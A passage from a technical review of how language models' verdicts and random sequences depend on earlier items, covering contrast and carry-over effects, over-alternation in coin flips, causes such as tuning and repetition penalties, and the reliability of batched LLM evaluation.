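| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | −11.3 points | +11.3 points |
| Balanced | −0.101 | −10.1 points | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | −5.3 points | −5.3 points |

Under the formula, every kind of history made the models more lenient, and "no" was 6.0 points less common after mostly-no histories than after mostly-yes ones, a small contrast effect. On Temkit's interpretation, "no" was 16.6 points more common after mostly-no histories, which is substantial carry-over.

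In a chart of the twelve models, the paper labels negative scores as conforming to the history, but a later analysis treats them as resisting it. That analysis reports an average score of −0.116 for items whose expected answer was the opposite of the history's usual answer. Temkit attributes this to the models staying close to their own view of these items. But the score measures change from the verdict on the same item judged alone, so a model that kept its view would score zero.

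An appendix gives raw counts for five forum comments judged by GPT-4.1 Nano, including one that calls a proposal "the dumbest idea I've ever heard". When the model judged each comment alone, it found it inappropriate in all ten attempts. After ten earlier exchanges with mostly "no" (not inappropriate) answers, it found each one appropriate in all ten. The appendix scores each change as −1.00, in line with the formula. Temkit calls these extreme cases, but they are five of the experiment's seven ambiguous comments. They do not rule out carry-over for other comments, because a comment that already gets "no" every time can't get it more often.

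Temkit also measured the probability that GPT-4.1 Nano assigned to "Yes" as the first word of its reply about code. The average was 13% when the model judged each item alone and rose after both mostly-no and mostly-yes histories. This matches the formula and contradicts Temkit's interpretation of the mostly-no scores.

With the same model and code, the score after fifty balanced exchanges was −0.30. If "yes" starts at about 13%, "no" can rise by only 13 points, so the score can hardly represent a 30-point rise unless many replies began with some other word. In that case, the first-word figure would be a poor guide to the final verdicts.

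All three details favour the formula, but they come from one of the twelve models. The description of Temkit's released data and code calls the finding "Assimilation, not contrast" but does not explain the negative scores. The released records list each verdict with the history before it, so counting the "no" answers after each history would settle the question. Without that count, the direction of the overall result is uncertain, and *AMEL* is not good evidence for either carry-over or contrast.

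Even with the sign settled, the experiment could not separate the effect of copying earlier verdicts from the effect of comparing the next item with earlier ones. The verdicts in its histories were correct, so a history of mostly "no" verdicts was also a history of mostly bad code, offensive comments or unhealthy meals. Copying the verdicts would make "no" more likely for the next item, while comparison with the bad items would make it less likely, and the scores measure only the net effect.

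Some findings hold whether the score is positive or negative. The most common answer changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. Histories of five and fifty exchanges had about the same effect. The earlier judgments also mattered more than the mere presence of earlier text. When Temkit replaced fifty balanced judgments about code with fifty questions such as what the capital of France is, the score shrank toward zero, from −0.30 to −0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from −0.45 to −0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B.

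Those figures undermine another of Temkit's conclusions, that the position of lopsided exchanges makes no difference. The same two models judged code after fifty exchanges, five with mostly "no" answers and 45 balanced. The average score was −0.36 with the five at the start, −0.39 at the end and −0.38 when they were spread out. But fifty balanced exchanges alone gave these models an average of about −0.375, so the five may have had no effect, in which case moving them could not have made a difference.

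### Why sorted items can't reveal carry-over

Most of Temkit's tests used histories written in advance. In a further test, three models built up their own histories by judging all 21 items of one kind in a single conversation. In one version, the clearly good items came first, then the ambiguous ones and then the clearly bad ones. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by position 14. Temkit describes this as a self-reinforcing bias, in which early approvals encourage more approvals and later rejections more rejections.

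A model that judged each item in a separate call would produce much the same curve, because the clearly bad items began at about position 14. Temkit concedes in an appendix that the test can't distinguish between the two explanations. The average score in the sorted conversations was −0.015, not significantly different from zero.

Running the same items in reverse order would help distinguish carry-over from contrast. The ambiguous items would stay in the middle but follow seven rejections instead of seven approvals. If the model rejected them more often than in the original order, that would be carry-over, and if less often, contrast.

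### When each direction appears

Whether models repeat earlier answers seems to depend most on the type of task. Their judgments tend to shift away from earlier items when they are judging merit and the context contains better or worse items. They tend to repeat themselves when an earlier reply can serve as a template, as with a refusal or an agent's next move.

| Task | Form of the answers | Layout | Direction found |
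|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing coin flips | Heads or tails | One reply | Away from the last flip in most models |
| Continuing a repeated coin pattern | Heads or tails | One prompt | Towards the pattern |
| Scoring search results | 0 to 3 | Whole batch in one prompt | Usually away from the quality of earlier passages |
| Judging research proposals | Accept or reject | Thirty in one context | Away from the last verdict |
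| Deciding refund requests | Approve or deny | Past cases in the prompt | Away from the cases' merits, often towards their recorded decisions |
| Answering factual or harmful questions | Free text | Many turns | Towards the last behaviour, partly because of similar questions |
| Judging code, comments and meals | Yes or no | Many turns | Uncertain |

The form of the answer doesn't predict whether a model shows contrast or repetition. Contrast appears with both numerical scores and accept-or-reject verdicts, yet recorded "approve" and "deny" decisions could still shift a model's answers towards them. Free text gives a model more to copy than a single word does, which may help explain why refusals recur. But no experiment in the table compared free text with one-word answers on the same items.

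In the table, batches in one prompt are loosely associated with contrast and conversations with carry-over, but the layout may not be the cause because the conversations involved different tasks from the batches. An experimenter could test whether layout matters by giving the same model the same essays in both layouts, with the same earlier verdicts written into each.

The wording of a prompt can reverse the direction even within one task and layout, as it did in the slot-machine experiment.

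Uncertainty about an item affects the size of the shift more than its direction. In *AMEL*, the average shift was 0.36 standard deviations for items that got the most divided verdicts from a model when judged alone, and 0.15 for items that always got the same verdict. Baseball umpires' calls also shifted more on close pitches.

Temkit also reports a correlation of 0.47 between uncertainty and the size of the shift, ignoring its direction, but chance would produce some of this correlation. If a model says "yes" to an item half the time, two sets of ten attempts will differ by about 18 percentage points on average, even with no history in either, while an item that always gets the same verdict will show no difference.

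## Where the dependence comes from

A model that switches between heads and tails too often may have learned to do so from human-written text or from later instruction training. The decoding procedure or the layout of the answer could also be responsible. The table states each explanation as a premise and gives a prediction whose failure could count against it.

| Explanation | Premises | Prediction |
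|---|---|---|
| Copying | The training text contains coin flips that people invented, and the model reproduces them. | Such sequences are common in the training text, and the model's flips resemble them. |
| A general idea of randomness | The model has learned that random things look well mixed, and it applies this to any random process. | The model alternates too often in new sequences and in tasks without coins. |
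| Later training | A base model has little preference for switching, and instruction tuning adds or strengthens one. | The base model alternates less than its tuned version. |
| Decoding or format | The rules for choosing tokens, or the layout of the answer, favour a switch. | The same model alternates less under other rules or in another layout. |

More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, training on human text could give a model a mild preference for switching, and later training could strengthen it. Most of the evidence concerns invented sequences, so it is weaker evidence about what causes contrast and carry-over between judged items.

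### Coin flips in the training text

Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched samples of the kind of text used to train models for stretches of at least ten Hs and Ts. They found 13 stretches, totaling 161 flips, in 115,000 documents from a statistics question-and-answer site. They found two in one million documents from Dolma, an open training corpus, and none in 500,000 web pages from the C4 corpus. For 500,000 Wikipedia documents, the paper gives conflicting counts of zero and two.

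They also counted short H/T strings in six large corpora. After an H, the next letter was another H 62% to 81% of the time. H was less likely after a T in every corpus, so the repetition isn't just due to H being common. The difference gives a lag-1 autocorrelation between 0.05 and 0.38, whereas the autocorrelation in the models' coin flips is negative. Most of these strings had nothing to do with coins. Of 2,202 Dolma documents that contained them, about 65% were computer code, and none had coin-flip words near the letters.

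These results count against the simplest form of copying, in which a model has memorised many printed coin flips or continues H/T strings as they usually appear. Models could still have seen invented flips in training. At two sequences per million documents, a corpus of a billion documents would contain about 2,000 sequences. The main search would also have missed flips written as words or as 0s and 1s, and it didn't cover the example conversations that developers use in later training.

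Copying human sequences also predicts too little alternation. The 13 sequences from the statistics site alternated 58% of the time, close to the usual human rate of 60%, while most of the models alternated about 71%. GPT-3.5 also repeated digits far less often than people did. A model that only reproduced human sequences at temperature 1 would not alternate more or repeat less than people do.

The search also did not explain why Llama 3 nearly always begins with HTHH. Only 3 of 54 short sequences on the statistics site began that way, while 14 began with HHHH.

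Human writing could still be the source in less direct ways. People who write answer keys avoid long runs of one letter, as the SAT keys showed. A curated list of names or examples rarely includes the same item twice, and writers often avoid repeating a word. A model could learn from such text that the next item usually differs from the last without seeing a sequence of coin flips, so a search for H/T strings can't test this explanation.

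### Random processes without coins

If models have a general idea of randomness, they should alternate too often even when the prompt doesn't mention coins. Van Koevering and Kleinberg tested six models with eight descriptions of a random process with two equally likely outcomes, such as odd and even die rolls, random bits, steps to the left or right, and the assignment of patients to treatment or control. Every model alternated more than half the time under every description.

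However, the gap between the descriptions with the highest and lowest alternation rates was about 3 percentage points for one model and 32 for another. All six models alternated most when they assigned patients, at rates of 66% to 80%.

The high alternation rate for patients may come partly from the way real clinical trials assign them. Many trials assign patients in blocks to keep the two groups equal in size. If every block of four contains two treatments and two controls in random order, neighbouring patients within a block differ two thirds of the time, and the overall alternation rate is 62.5%. A model that imitated this practice would alternate more often than the 50% expected from independent assignments, although its lists would look right for a trial. The prompt asked for random assignment with equal probability and didn't mention blocks.

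Van Koevering and Kleinberg suggest that wording about balance, such as "every other patient", leads models to alternate more often. They found explicit wording about alternation in 113 of 16,611 documents with clinical language. The two-outcome sequences in the clinical text alternated only 33% of the time, so the models can't have learned their high alternation rate from those sequences.

The eight descriptions varied less than they seem to, because every prompt required the answer in the letters H and T. In the die task, H stood for odd and T for even. The letters alone might have made a model write something like coin flips. That explanation is less likely because GPT-3.5 also switched too often in yes-or-no lists and avoided repeated digits. The tendency therefore extends beyond coin flips, but these tests don't show how models acquired it.

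### Continuing a sequence that has already begun

Van Koevering and Kleinberg next tested whether models recall whole sequences. They took 50 sequences from each of five models, cut each sequence after four or ten flips, and asked the same model to complete it. The new flips matched the originals at 46% to 54% of positions, about what chance would produce, and no continuation matched exactly. This is good evidence that models don't usually recite stored sequences.

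The continuations did resemble the originals in how often each pair of neighbouring flips (HH, HT, TH and TT) occurred, with correlations from 0.20 for GPT-3.5 to 0.79 for Gemma 2. The researchers conclude that models match their flips to the statistics of the opening. But the same model produced both the original and the continuation, so both would contain many HTs and THs even if the opening had no effect.

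Their measurements of the next flip are better evidence. They gave each model a short history they chose and estimated the probability of heads from the model's most likely next tokens.

| Model | Heads after TH | Heads after HT | Heads after HHHH | Heads after TTTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 87% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 48% | 71% | 57% | 53% |
| Llama 3 | 16% | 59% | 74% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 | 23% | 51% | 74% | 47% |
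| Gemma 2 | 40% | 77% | 27% | 21% |

After two different flips, all five models gave heads a lower chance when the last flip was heads, which is negative recency. After four identical flips, only GPT-4 still showed negative recency. The two Llama models were more likely to predict heads after four heads than after four tails, which is positive recency.

The Llama models tend to switch when the recent flips have alternated and to repeat when they have repeated, much as the models in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* took up a repeating pattern. This could make alternation self-sustaining once it has begun. The Llama models therefore don't seem to follow a fixed rule that the other side is due. GPT-4, by contrast, predicted a switch after every history in the table, including the streaks.

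### Spaces between the letters

The layout of the answer can reverse the direction of the dependence. Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked for twenty flips, either with spaces between the letters (H T H T) or without (HTHT), and collected 100 sequences in each format.

| Model | Alternation with spaces | Alternation without spaces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.2% | 59.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.9% | 38.2% |
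| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.7% | 38.4% |

Without spaces, both Llama models repeated flips more often than a fair coin would, but GPT-4 still alternated 59.7% of the time. The researchers' claim that over-alternation requires the spaced format is therefore too strong for GPT-4. The bias also appeared with commas and with the words "Heads" and "Tails", so spaces are not its only trigger.

Tokenization may explain the reversal. When spaces separate the flips, each flip is its own token, but without spaces a model can write HH or HT as one token and so choose two flips at once. The reversal may also occur because unspaced letters resemble strings in computer code, where an H is usually followed by another H.

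The researchers tried to test the role of two-flip tokens by forbidding Llama 3.1 to use them. But in this test Llama 3.1 had written none even before the ban, so the small change in its alternation rate, from 62.4% to 64.0%, doesn't support their conclusion that these tokens don't explain the model's behaviour. Repeating the test with unspaced flips would be more informative. If the ban then raised the alternation rate from 38% to about 65%, two-flip tokens would be the likely cause of the reversal.

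### Signs of the next flip inside the network

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Van Koevering and Kleinberg examined the activity in these layers in four open-weight models. They trained a probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict the next flip from a layer's activity. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which token would be most likely at that point.

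The probes were about as accurate at the start of the network as at the end, with accuracies of 61% to 89% depending on the model. The logit lens was right only 18% to 39% of the time at the start. Its accuracy stayed near or below 50% through most of the network in three of the models, and reached 66% to 89% at the end. The researchers conclude that the network holds information about the next flip from the first layer but converts it into a preference for one token only near the output.

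A high probe score at the first layer doesn't mean that the model has formed an expectation about a coin. That layer receives the latest flip as input, and in an alternating sequence the latest flip predicts the next one. If a model alternates 65% of the time, a probe that always predicts the opposite of the last flip will be right 65% of the time. Llama 3.1's probe scored 63% at the first layer, so it may have detected only the latest flip.

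By the end of the network, the model's scores are already higher for the flip that usually comes next, before any decoding rule has acted on them. Random sampling therefore can't be the source of the preference.

### Base models and their tuned versions

The most direct evidence on later training comes from comparing a base model with tuned versions of it. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, each at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They asked every model for lists of ten random whole numbers from 0 to 10.

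A fair list of this kind contains about three repeats on average, and only about one list in 650 has none. The base models most often wrote lists with three repeats, as a real random number generator did. All the tuned models most often wrote lists with no repeats.

The tuned version closest to the base model had only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The others had also learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, and some had further training as well. Avoidance of repeats therefore seems to grow with later training, at least in this model family.

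Counting repeats can't show how a model avoids them. In most of the tuned models, particular numbers tended to appear at particular places in the list. A model that always gave the same list of ten different numbers would also produce no repeats, without checking each number against the earlier ones. West and Potts note that the base model sometimes needed slightly different prompt wording, which could account for some of the difference.

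They also found that tuned models depended on earlier events in a game differently from base models. The models played ten rounds of rock paper scissors and could see the previous rounds. Every tuned version was more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models showed no such consistent pattern.

Other studies have followed models through more stages of training, but they measured single answers in separate calls. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to draw one value at a time from stated distributions, such as a coin that lands on one side 70% of the time. They measured the share of probability that the models assigned to the wrong answers. In OLMo-2, a model with a fully public training process, this share grew at every stage.

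| OLMo-2 stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After learning from example answers | 0.321 |
| After learning from preferred and rejected answers | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.442 |

More training alone doesn't have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 given trillions of extra tokens of ordinary training, with no instructions, had an error of 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version had an error of 0.540. Jang and colleagues also varied the amount of tuning by moving a model's parameters part of the way from their base values to their tuned values. The error rose with the amount of tuning in both model families they tested.

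*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* adds that tuning can create a new bias as well as strengthen an old one. Base models chose multiples of ten (other than the ends of the range) at 92% to 112% of the rate expected by chance, while tuned models chose them at 12% of that rate or less. Round numbers probably look less random to people, so tuning may have brought the models' choices closer to what people consider random. However, the base models saw two worked examples first, so the prompts were not identical.

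### How tuning could increase alternation

The same change in a model could produce both negative recency and a skew in single answers, though the two are different. Tuning seems to concentrate probability on the answers that a model already prefers, much as a lower temperature does. Suppose a base model has learned from human text to switch 60% of the time. If tuning sharpened its preferences as much as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.45 would, the rate would rise to 71%, about the level in most of the tuned models.

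This would explain how models could learn from people and still alternate more than people do. But it only works if the base model already has a preference, and West and Potts found little sign of one in their number lists. For numbers, tuning seems to have either added the avoidance of repeats or brought out a tendency the base model didn't normally show.

*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* suggests that tuning may let a model use human-made random sequences it saw earlier in training, or may make the model less repetitive in general. Both effects would increase alternation, so comparing a base model with its tuned version on one prompt can't distinguish them.

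The difference between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 also suggests that training matters, but not which stage of it. The two share a tokenizer, yet only Llama 3 has the fixed HTHH opening, and its flips were much easier to predict. Their smaller versions alternated at almost the same rate, so the comparison provides little evidence about what causes alternation itself. There is also some doubt about which larger model the researchers tested, because one table in the paper lists the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 under a Llama 3 name and another lists it under a Llama 3.1 name. Van Koevering and Kleinberg acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of training data, instruction tuning and decoding.

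### Penalties for repeated tokens

Some decoding settings create negative recency even when the model has no preference at all. Developers use them to stop models from getting stuck on the same words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule for two common settings:

new score = score − α × (times the token has appeared) − β (if it has appeared at all).

Here α is the frequency penalty and β is the presence penalty. Suppose a model gives "heads" and "tails" equal scores at every step and no other token is possible. The table shows the chance that the next flip is heads at temperature 1, with either penalty set to 1.

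| Flips so far | No penalty | Presence penalty | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| H | 50% | 27% | 27% |
| HH | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| HT | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| HHHT | 50% | 50% | 12% |

After one head, either penalty lowers the score of "heads" by 1, which makes tails 2.7 times as likely as heads. The presence penalty stops mattering once both words have appeared, because it lowers both scores equally. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model with only 256 possible tokens. Every common token soon appears, so the penalties then shift all their scores together and fail to stop repeated phrases.

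The frequency penalty acts whenever the counts of heads and tails differ. Over a long series, it makes this fair model alternate about 60% of the time, the same rate as people. However, the penalty depends on the counts, not on the latest flip. After HHHT, in the last row, it favours another tail, whereas a preference for alternation would favour a head.

At temperature 0, a frequency penalty can produce repetition followed by alternation. If "heads" starts with a score 2 points higher than "tails" and each use lowers a token's score by 0.3, the model writes "heads" seven times before the penalty outweighs that lead, then strictly alternates between the two. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) describes a related cycle in ordinary text, where a model repeats one token until the penalty grows too large, then starts repeating another.

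A third setting, the repetition penalty, divides the score of a used token by a number θ if the score is positive and multiplies it by θ if it is negative. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026) reports that Ollama, a program for running models, applies this penalty by default with θ at 1.1. If both sides of the coin have a score of 20, the penalty after the first head lowers the chance of another from 50% to 14%. If both have a score of 5, it lowers the chance only to 39%, although the model's original probabilities are the same. The same setting can therefore have very different effects on different models. As with a presence penalty, two equal scores become equal again once both words have appeared.

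These penalties also affect punctuation that an answer needs to repeat. In a test on 200 real specifications for JSON, a structured data format, Hollows found that a repetition penalty of 1.3 cut the share of valid outputs from 97% to 23%.

Penalties probably don't explain the main coin-flip results. Van Koevering and Kleinberg list no penalty among their decoding settings, and the other early study of coin flips used OpenAI's defaults, which apply none. Another common setting, top-p, discards the least likely tokens before sampling. According to *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, it added little to the skew already present in the models' own probabilities.

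Penalties are a more serious concern for the 2024 experiment on threshold priming, in which models scored batches of passages from 0 to 3. Chen and colleagues set the frequency penalty to 1 for their two Llama models. After one of these models has written the score 3 four times, the penalty lowers that token's logit by 4, which divides its odds against an unused token by about 55. Later passages would then get fewer 3s, which would look like contrast even if the model judged every passage independently.

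The penalty can't easily explain the whole result, however. The settings listed for the GPT models include no penalty, and those models showed larger shifts than the Llama models. The effect in Llama was also weakest in the longest batches, where the penalty on repeated scores should have built up the most. The Llama tests are still worth repeating with the penalty at 0. A value of 1 turns a repetition penalty off but leaves a frequency penalty on, so an experimenter can easily confuse the two.

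### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A good experiment would need a family of models with public checkpoints from each stage of training, such as Olmo 3. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters and trained from the same base model. They include versions after supervised fine-tuning, preference learning and reinforcement learning. Six others went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Testing these would show whether reinforcement learning alone can produce alternation.

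The experimenter would give every checkpoint the same plain-text prompts and short histories, such as HHHH, TTTT, HTHT and THTH. They would read the probability of the next flip directly, with no penalties applied, to exclude the effects of decoding. A few more comparisons would test the four explanations.

| Comparison | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Small models trained with and without human-invented sequences in their text | Copying: the preference for switching disappears without those sequences. |
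| H and T against two made-up words, with the process described as random or as an ordinary record | A general idea of randomness: the preference appears with both pairs of symbols, but only when the process is random. |
| The base model against each later checkpoint | Later training: the preference appears or grows at a particular stage. |
| Model probabilities against sampled text with a penalty, and spaced against unspaced answers | Decoding or format: the preference appears only with the penalty or in one layout. |

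Another pair of prompts would help show whether tuning adds a bias toward switching or brings out an existing one. The experimenter could give the base model the same flips, described either as the output of a real coin or as a list a student made up. If the base model predicts more switches for the student's list, it has already learned how people invent random sequences, and tuning may have taught it to write that way when a user asks for a coin flip. If the base model predicts switches equally often under both descriptions but the tuned model switches too often, the bias more likely came from tuning.

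## What dependence does to batched evaluation

A researcher who wants a language model to label 100,000 posts can send each post in a separate call, or put several in one prompt and ask for a label for each. Cheng, Kasai and Yu introduced the second method, batch prompting, in 2023. It is cheaper because it takes fewer calls and saves tokens by sending the instructions once per batch instead of once per post. But it also puts earlier posts and labels into the context of later ones, so they can affect later labels through contrast and carry-over.

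### What batching saves

Batching greatly reduces the number of calls. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, give the example of 100,000 texts that each need four kinds of label. Requesting one label for one text per call takes 400,000 calls, while putting 25 texts in each prompt and requesting all four labels together takes 4,000.

Pipal and colleagues tested eight models on 3,962 tweets labelled by trained coders, in batches of 1 to 1,000. For six of the models, accuracy with 100 tweets per prompt was within 2 percentage points of accuracy with one, at less than a fifth of the token cost. The other two, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, lost 27 to 36 points in the largest batches. The researchers conclude that batches of 25 to 100 are safe for most current models.

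However, they shuffled the tweets once, kept that order throughout and ran each condition once. The experiment measures how accurate batched labels are, but it can't show whether a tweet would get a different label in another batch.

Accuracy can stay the same while many verdicts change. Suppose a model grades 100 essays as pass or fail in two different sets of batches. It gets essays 1 to 20 wrong the first time and essays 21 to 40 wrong the second time. Its accuracy is 80% both times, yet 40 students get a different result. In general, the share of yes-or-no verdicts that change is

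errors in run A + errors in run B − 2 × errors common to both.

If both runs are wrong on 20% of the items, anything from 0% to 40% of the verdicts may have changed.

### Separability

Batching is harmless if each verdict depends only on its own item. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) calls this property separability. The verdict on an item must stay the same regardless of which other items share its prompt and where it appears among them. If Yᵢ(b) is the verdict on item i in arrangement b, then Yᵢ(b) must equal Yᵢ(b′) for every item and every pair of arrangements.

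Batching doesn't guarantee independent verdicts, because when the model gives the twelfth of 25 verdicts, its context contains all 25 texts and the first eleven verdicts.

One of their examples is a student's answer to a science question about how an organism's optimum condition relates to its range of tolerance. The student correctly wrote that the optimum lies within the range. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, marked the answer correct with 97% probability when it saw it alone. In one random batch of 25, it marked the same answer only partially correct, with almost 100% probability. It marked the answer partially correct again in a second batch and correct in a third. Rewording the instructions in the first batch made no difference.

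### How many decisions a new batch changes

Xie and Alanwar measured how often this happens in five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, using 2,000 items for each of three tasks. The models rated the harm in social media comments, marked short science answers and guessed star ratings from reviews. The researchers turned each rating into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether an answer was fully correct.

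Each of the five models judged every item alone and in batches of 25, always choosing the most probable token. The items were randomly divided into batches three times. The table shows the range across models. Its last column gives the effect of a trivial edit, either renaming the items' labels or rewording the instructions, whichever had the larger effect.

| Task | Decisions changed by a new random batch | Decisions changed by a trivial edit |
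|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments | 13.0% to 16.2% | 4.4% to 6.5% |
| Science answers | 10.7% to 21.7% | 4.2% to 8.4% |
| Star ratings | 2.9% to 3.9% | 1.3% to 2.2% |

On the harm and science tasks, about one decision in seven changed on average, but agreement with human labels hardly moved. Xie and Alanwar measured agreement with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen item with a positive human label gets a higher rating than one with a negative label, counting ties as half. Batching changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010 compared with judging each item alone, so someone who checked only AUROC would probably approve the batches.

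Star ratings were much more stable because the task is easier. The models separated good reviews from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 on the other tasks. A new batch still changed the rating of 16% to 21% of reviews, but mostly by one star and without crossing the threshold.

A model's confidence only partly predicts which verdicts are stable. On the harm and science tasks, verdicts that had low confidence when the item was shown alone changed between batches 14% to 38% of the time, while those that had high confidence still changed 6% to 21% of the time.

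Batching can also make models stricter or more lenient overall. In a separate sample, Gemma-4 flagged 58% of the comments that targeted a race when it judged them one at a time, but only 35% in batches. GLM-4's rate rose from 49% to 55%.

Four larger models (14 to 32 billion parameters) changed 5.9% to 14.6% of their decisions on the harm and science tasks. The main experiments did not include the leading proprietary models, so these rates may not apply to them. However, Li and Ding's three proprietary judges showed dependence between verdicts in batches of thirty proposals.

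### Order, position and neighbours

Moving an item to a new batch changes its neighbours, their order and its own position. Xie and Alanwar varied each of these separately. The table averages their results across the five smaller models and the harm and science tasks.

| What changed | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Order of the other items | 10.8% |
| Order of the whole batch, including the item's own position | 13.6% |
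| Neighbours and their order, with the item in the same position | 13.1% |
| Neighbours, order and position | 14.8% |

Reordering the same neighbours around an item accounts for about 73% of the changes that a completely new batch produces. The item's position accounts for about 12%, since varying it along with the neighbours and their order raises the rate of changes from 13.1% to 14.8%. By the same reasoning, the choice of neighbours accounts for about 8%. The remaining 7% comes from particular combinations of neighbours and position.

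Xie and Alanwar mainly report different shares, based on an underlying score that they infer from the decisions. Order accounts for 42% to 69% of the variation in this score between batches, and position for 9% to 32%. In a larger follow-up, the choice of neighbours accounted for 11% to 22%.

The underlying score also helps explain why accuracy hardly changes even though so many decisions do. In their statistical model, the share of decisions that change is proportional to the square root of the variation that the batch adds. If half the items are above the threshold, 4.5% of decisions change when the batch contributes 1% of all the variation in scores, and 14.4% change when it contributes 10%. The loss in AUROC is proportional to the variation itself, so it stays small.

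Negative recency or carry-over would produce the large effect of order, since both depend on what came just before. But reordering changes everything that comes before an item, so the effect doesn't show the direction of the dependence.

Reordering the other items in a batch changed 4.0% of decisions on the first item, compared with about 10% to 12% at the other positions tested. The model writes the first verdict before the others, so those verdicts can't influence it, although the other texts in the prompt still can.

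### Editing the earlier verdicts and texts

To separate the influence of texts from that of verdicts, Xie and Alanwar stopped each model just before it wrote its verdict on a target item. They edited the earlier verdicts or the neighbours' texts, then read the probabilities for the target's verdict again. They used 200 targets per task and placed each one both thirteenth and last in a batch of 25.

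On the harm and science tasks, replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions. Replacing the neighbours' texts but keeping the verdicts changed 9% to 26%. Both therefore matter, but either swap alone leaves verdicts that don't fit the texts beside them, which may cause some of the effect. Replacing both together, which removes the mismatch, changed 9% to 22%.

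Shuffling the model's own earlier verdicts changed 5% to 19% of decisions. A quota based only on the number of passes can't explain this, because shuffling doesn't change that number. Shuffling also pairs texts with verdicts given to other texts, which could explain some of the changes.

These figures don't show the direction of the effect, because a change from pass to fail counts the same as a change from fail to pass. A high rate could therefore come from negative recency or from carry-over. But some of the more extreme edits in the paper's appendix changed so many decisions that at least part of the effect must be carry-over.

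Suppose an edit sets every earlier verdict to the lowest level. If the model moves away from those verdicts, its decision on the target can change only by rising above the harm threshold. In ordinary batches, Qwen3-4B placed 60% of comments above that threshold, so at most 40% could rise. The edit changed 62% of its decisions, so at least 22% of all decisions must have fallen below the threshold, towards the edited verdicts. The table applies the same reasoning to four cases.

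| Model and task | Earlier verdicts all set to | Decisions changed | Most that could move away | Least that moved towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, harm | Lowest level | 62% | 40% | 22% |
| Granite, science answers | Lowest level | 60% | 41% | 19% |
| Gemma-4, harm | Highest level | 54% | 31% | 23% |
| GLM-4, science answers | Highest level | 53% | 41% | 12% |

These minimums assume that the 200 targets resemble the full set of 2,000 items. The edits create contexts that a model would hardly ever write itself, and Xie and Alanwar don't base their conclusions on them. But a milder edit suggests an effect in the same direction for Granite. Lowering each earlier verdict on the science answers by one level changed 54% of its decisions, of which at most 41% could have moved away.

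The reversals that Li and Ding found do not rule out carry-over from the verdicts, because contrast with the accepted proposals could have outweighed it. The edits here left the texts unchanged.

Low verdicts on earlier items seem to have little effect on the models' decisions unless real texts accompany them. Averaged over the five models and two tasks, setting all the earlier verdicts to the lowest level with the real texts in place changed about 44% of decisions. Replacing every neighbour's text with a dash changed about 21%, and using dashes with the lowest verdicts changed about 19%.

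A model that just copied the last verdict, or expected a streak of low verdicts to end, should react to the verdicts even when they are paired with dashes instead of texts. The result fits better with a model that works out how strict the grading is from the earlier texts and their verdicts, since a low verdict on a dash gives no information about how to rate a real comment. This evidence is only suggestive, because similar totals can hide changes in different directions.

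### The same question asked twice

A simple test of separability is to put the same question into a batch twice. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) applies this test to 21 small open models that return a probability for each possible answer to a question about a text. A model passed if its two sets of probabilities differed by no more than 5 percentage points.

OpenThai-SystemOne passed only 67% of these tests. It reads the text and all the questions as one sequence, so the second copy of a question comes after the first and can depend on it. When Feng reversed the order of the questions, the model's answers stayed within the limit in 13% of tests. The scores don't show whether the second answer moved away from the first, so they aren't evidence of negative recency.

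Another model, Bespoke-Nimble-9B, always gave duplicated questions the same answer but passed only 4% of the tests that reversed the order of the questions. It answers each question from a prompt that lists all the questions, so two copies of a question get nearly identical prompts, while reversing the list changes every prompt. Passing the duplicate test therefore does not establish separability.

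The other 19 models passed every batching test. Feng attributes this to their design, which processes each question independently even when a user sends many at once.

### How much information 100 verdicts contain

Dependence also affects how precisely a researcher can estimate an average. Suppose a model grades 100 essays and the researcher wants to know the pass rate. Let r be the lag-1 autocorrelation of the verdicts, and suppose the correlation fades to r² two essays apart, r³ three apart, and so on. The 100 verdicts then fix the pass rate about as precisely as

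100 × (1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent verdicts would. This is the effective sample size. It is 67 when r is +0.2 and 150 when r is −0.2. With a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points for independent verdicts, 6.1 points at +0.2 and 4.1 points at −0.2.

An effective sample size of 150 means that the pass rate varies less from run to run, not that the verdicts are more accurate. With negative recency, each pass makes the next one less likely, so chance surpluses of passes tend to cancel out, but the pass rate may still be wrong. In the extreme case, a model alternates between pass and fail without reading the essays. Then r is −1, the effective sample size is infinite, and exactly 50 of the 100 essays pass every time, whatever their quality.

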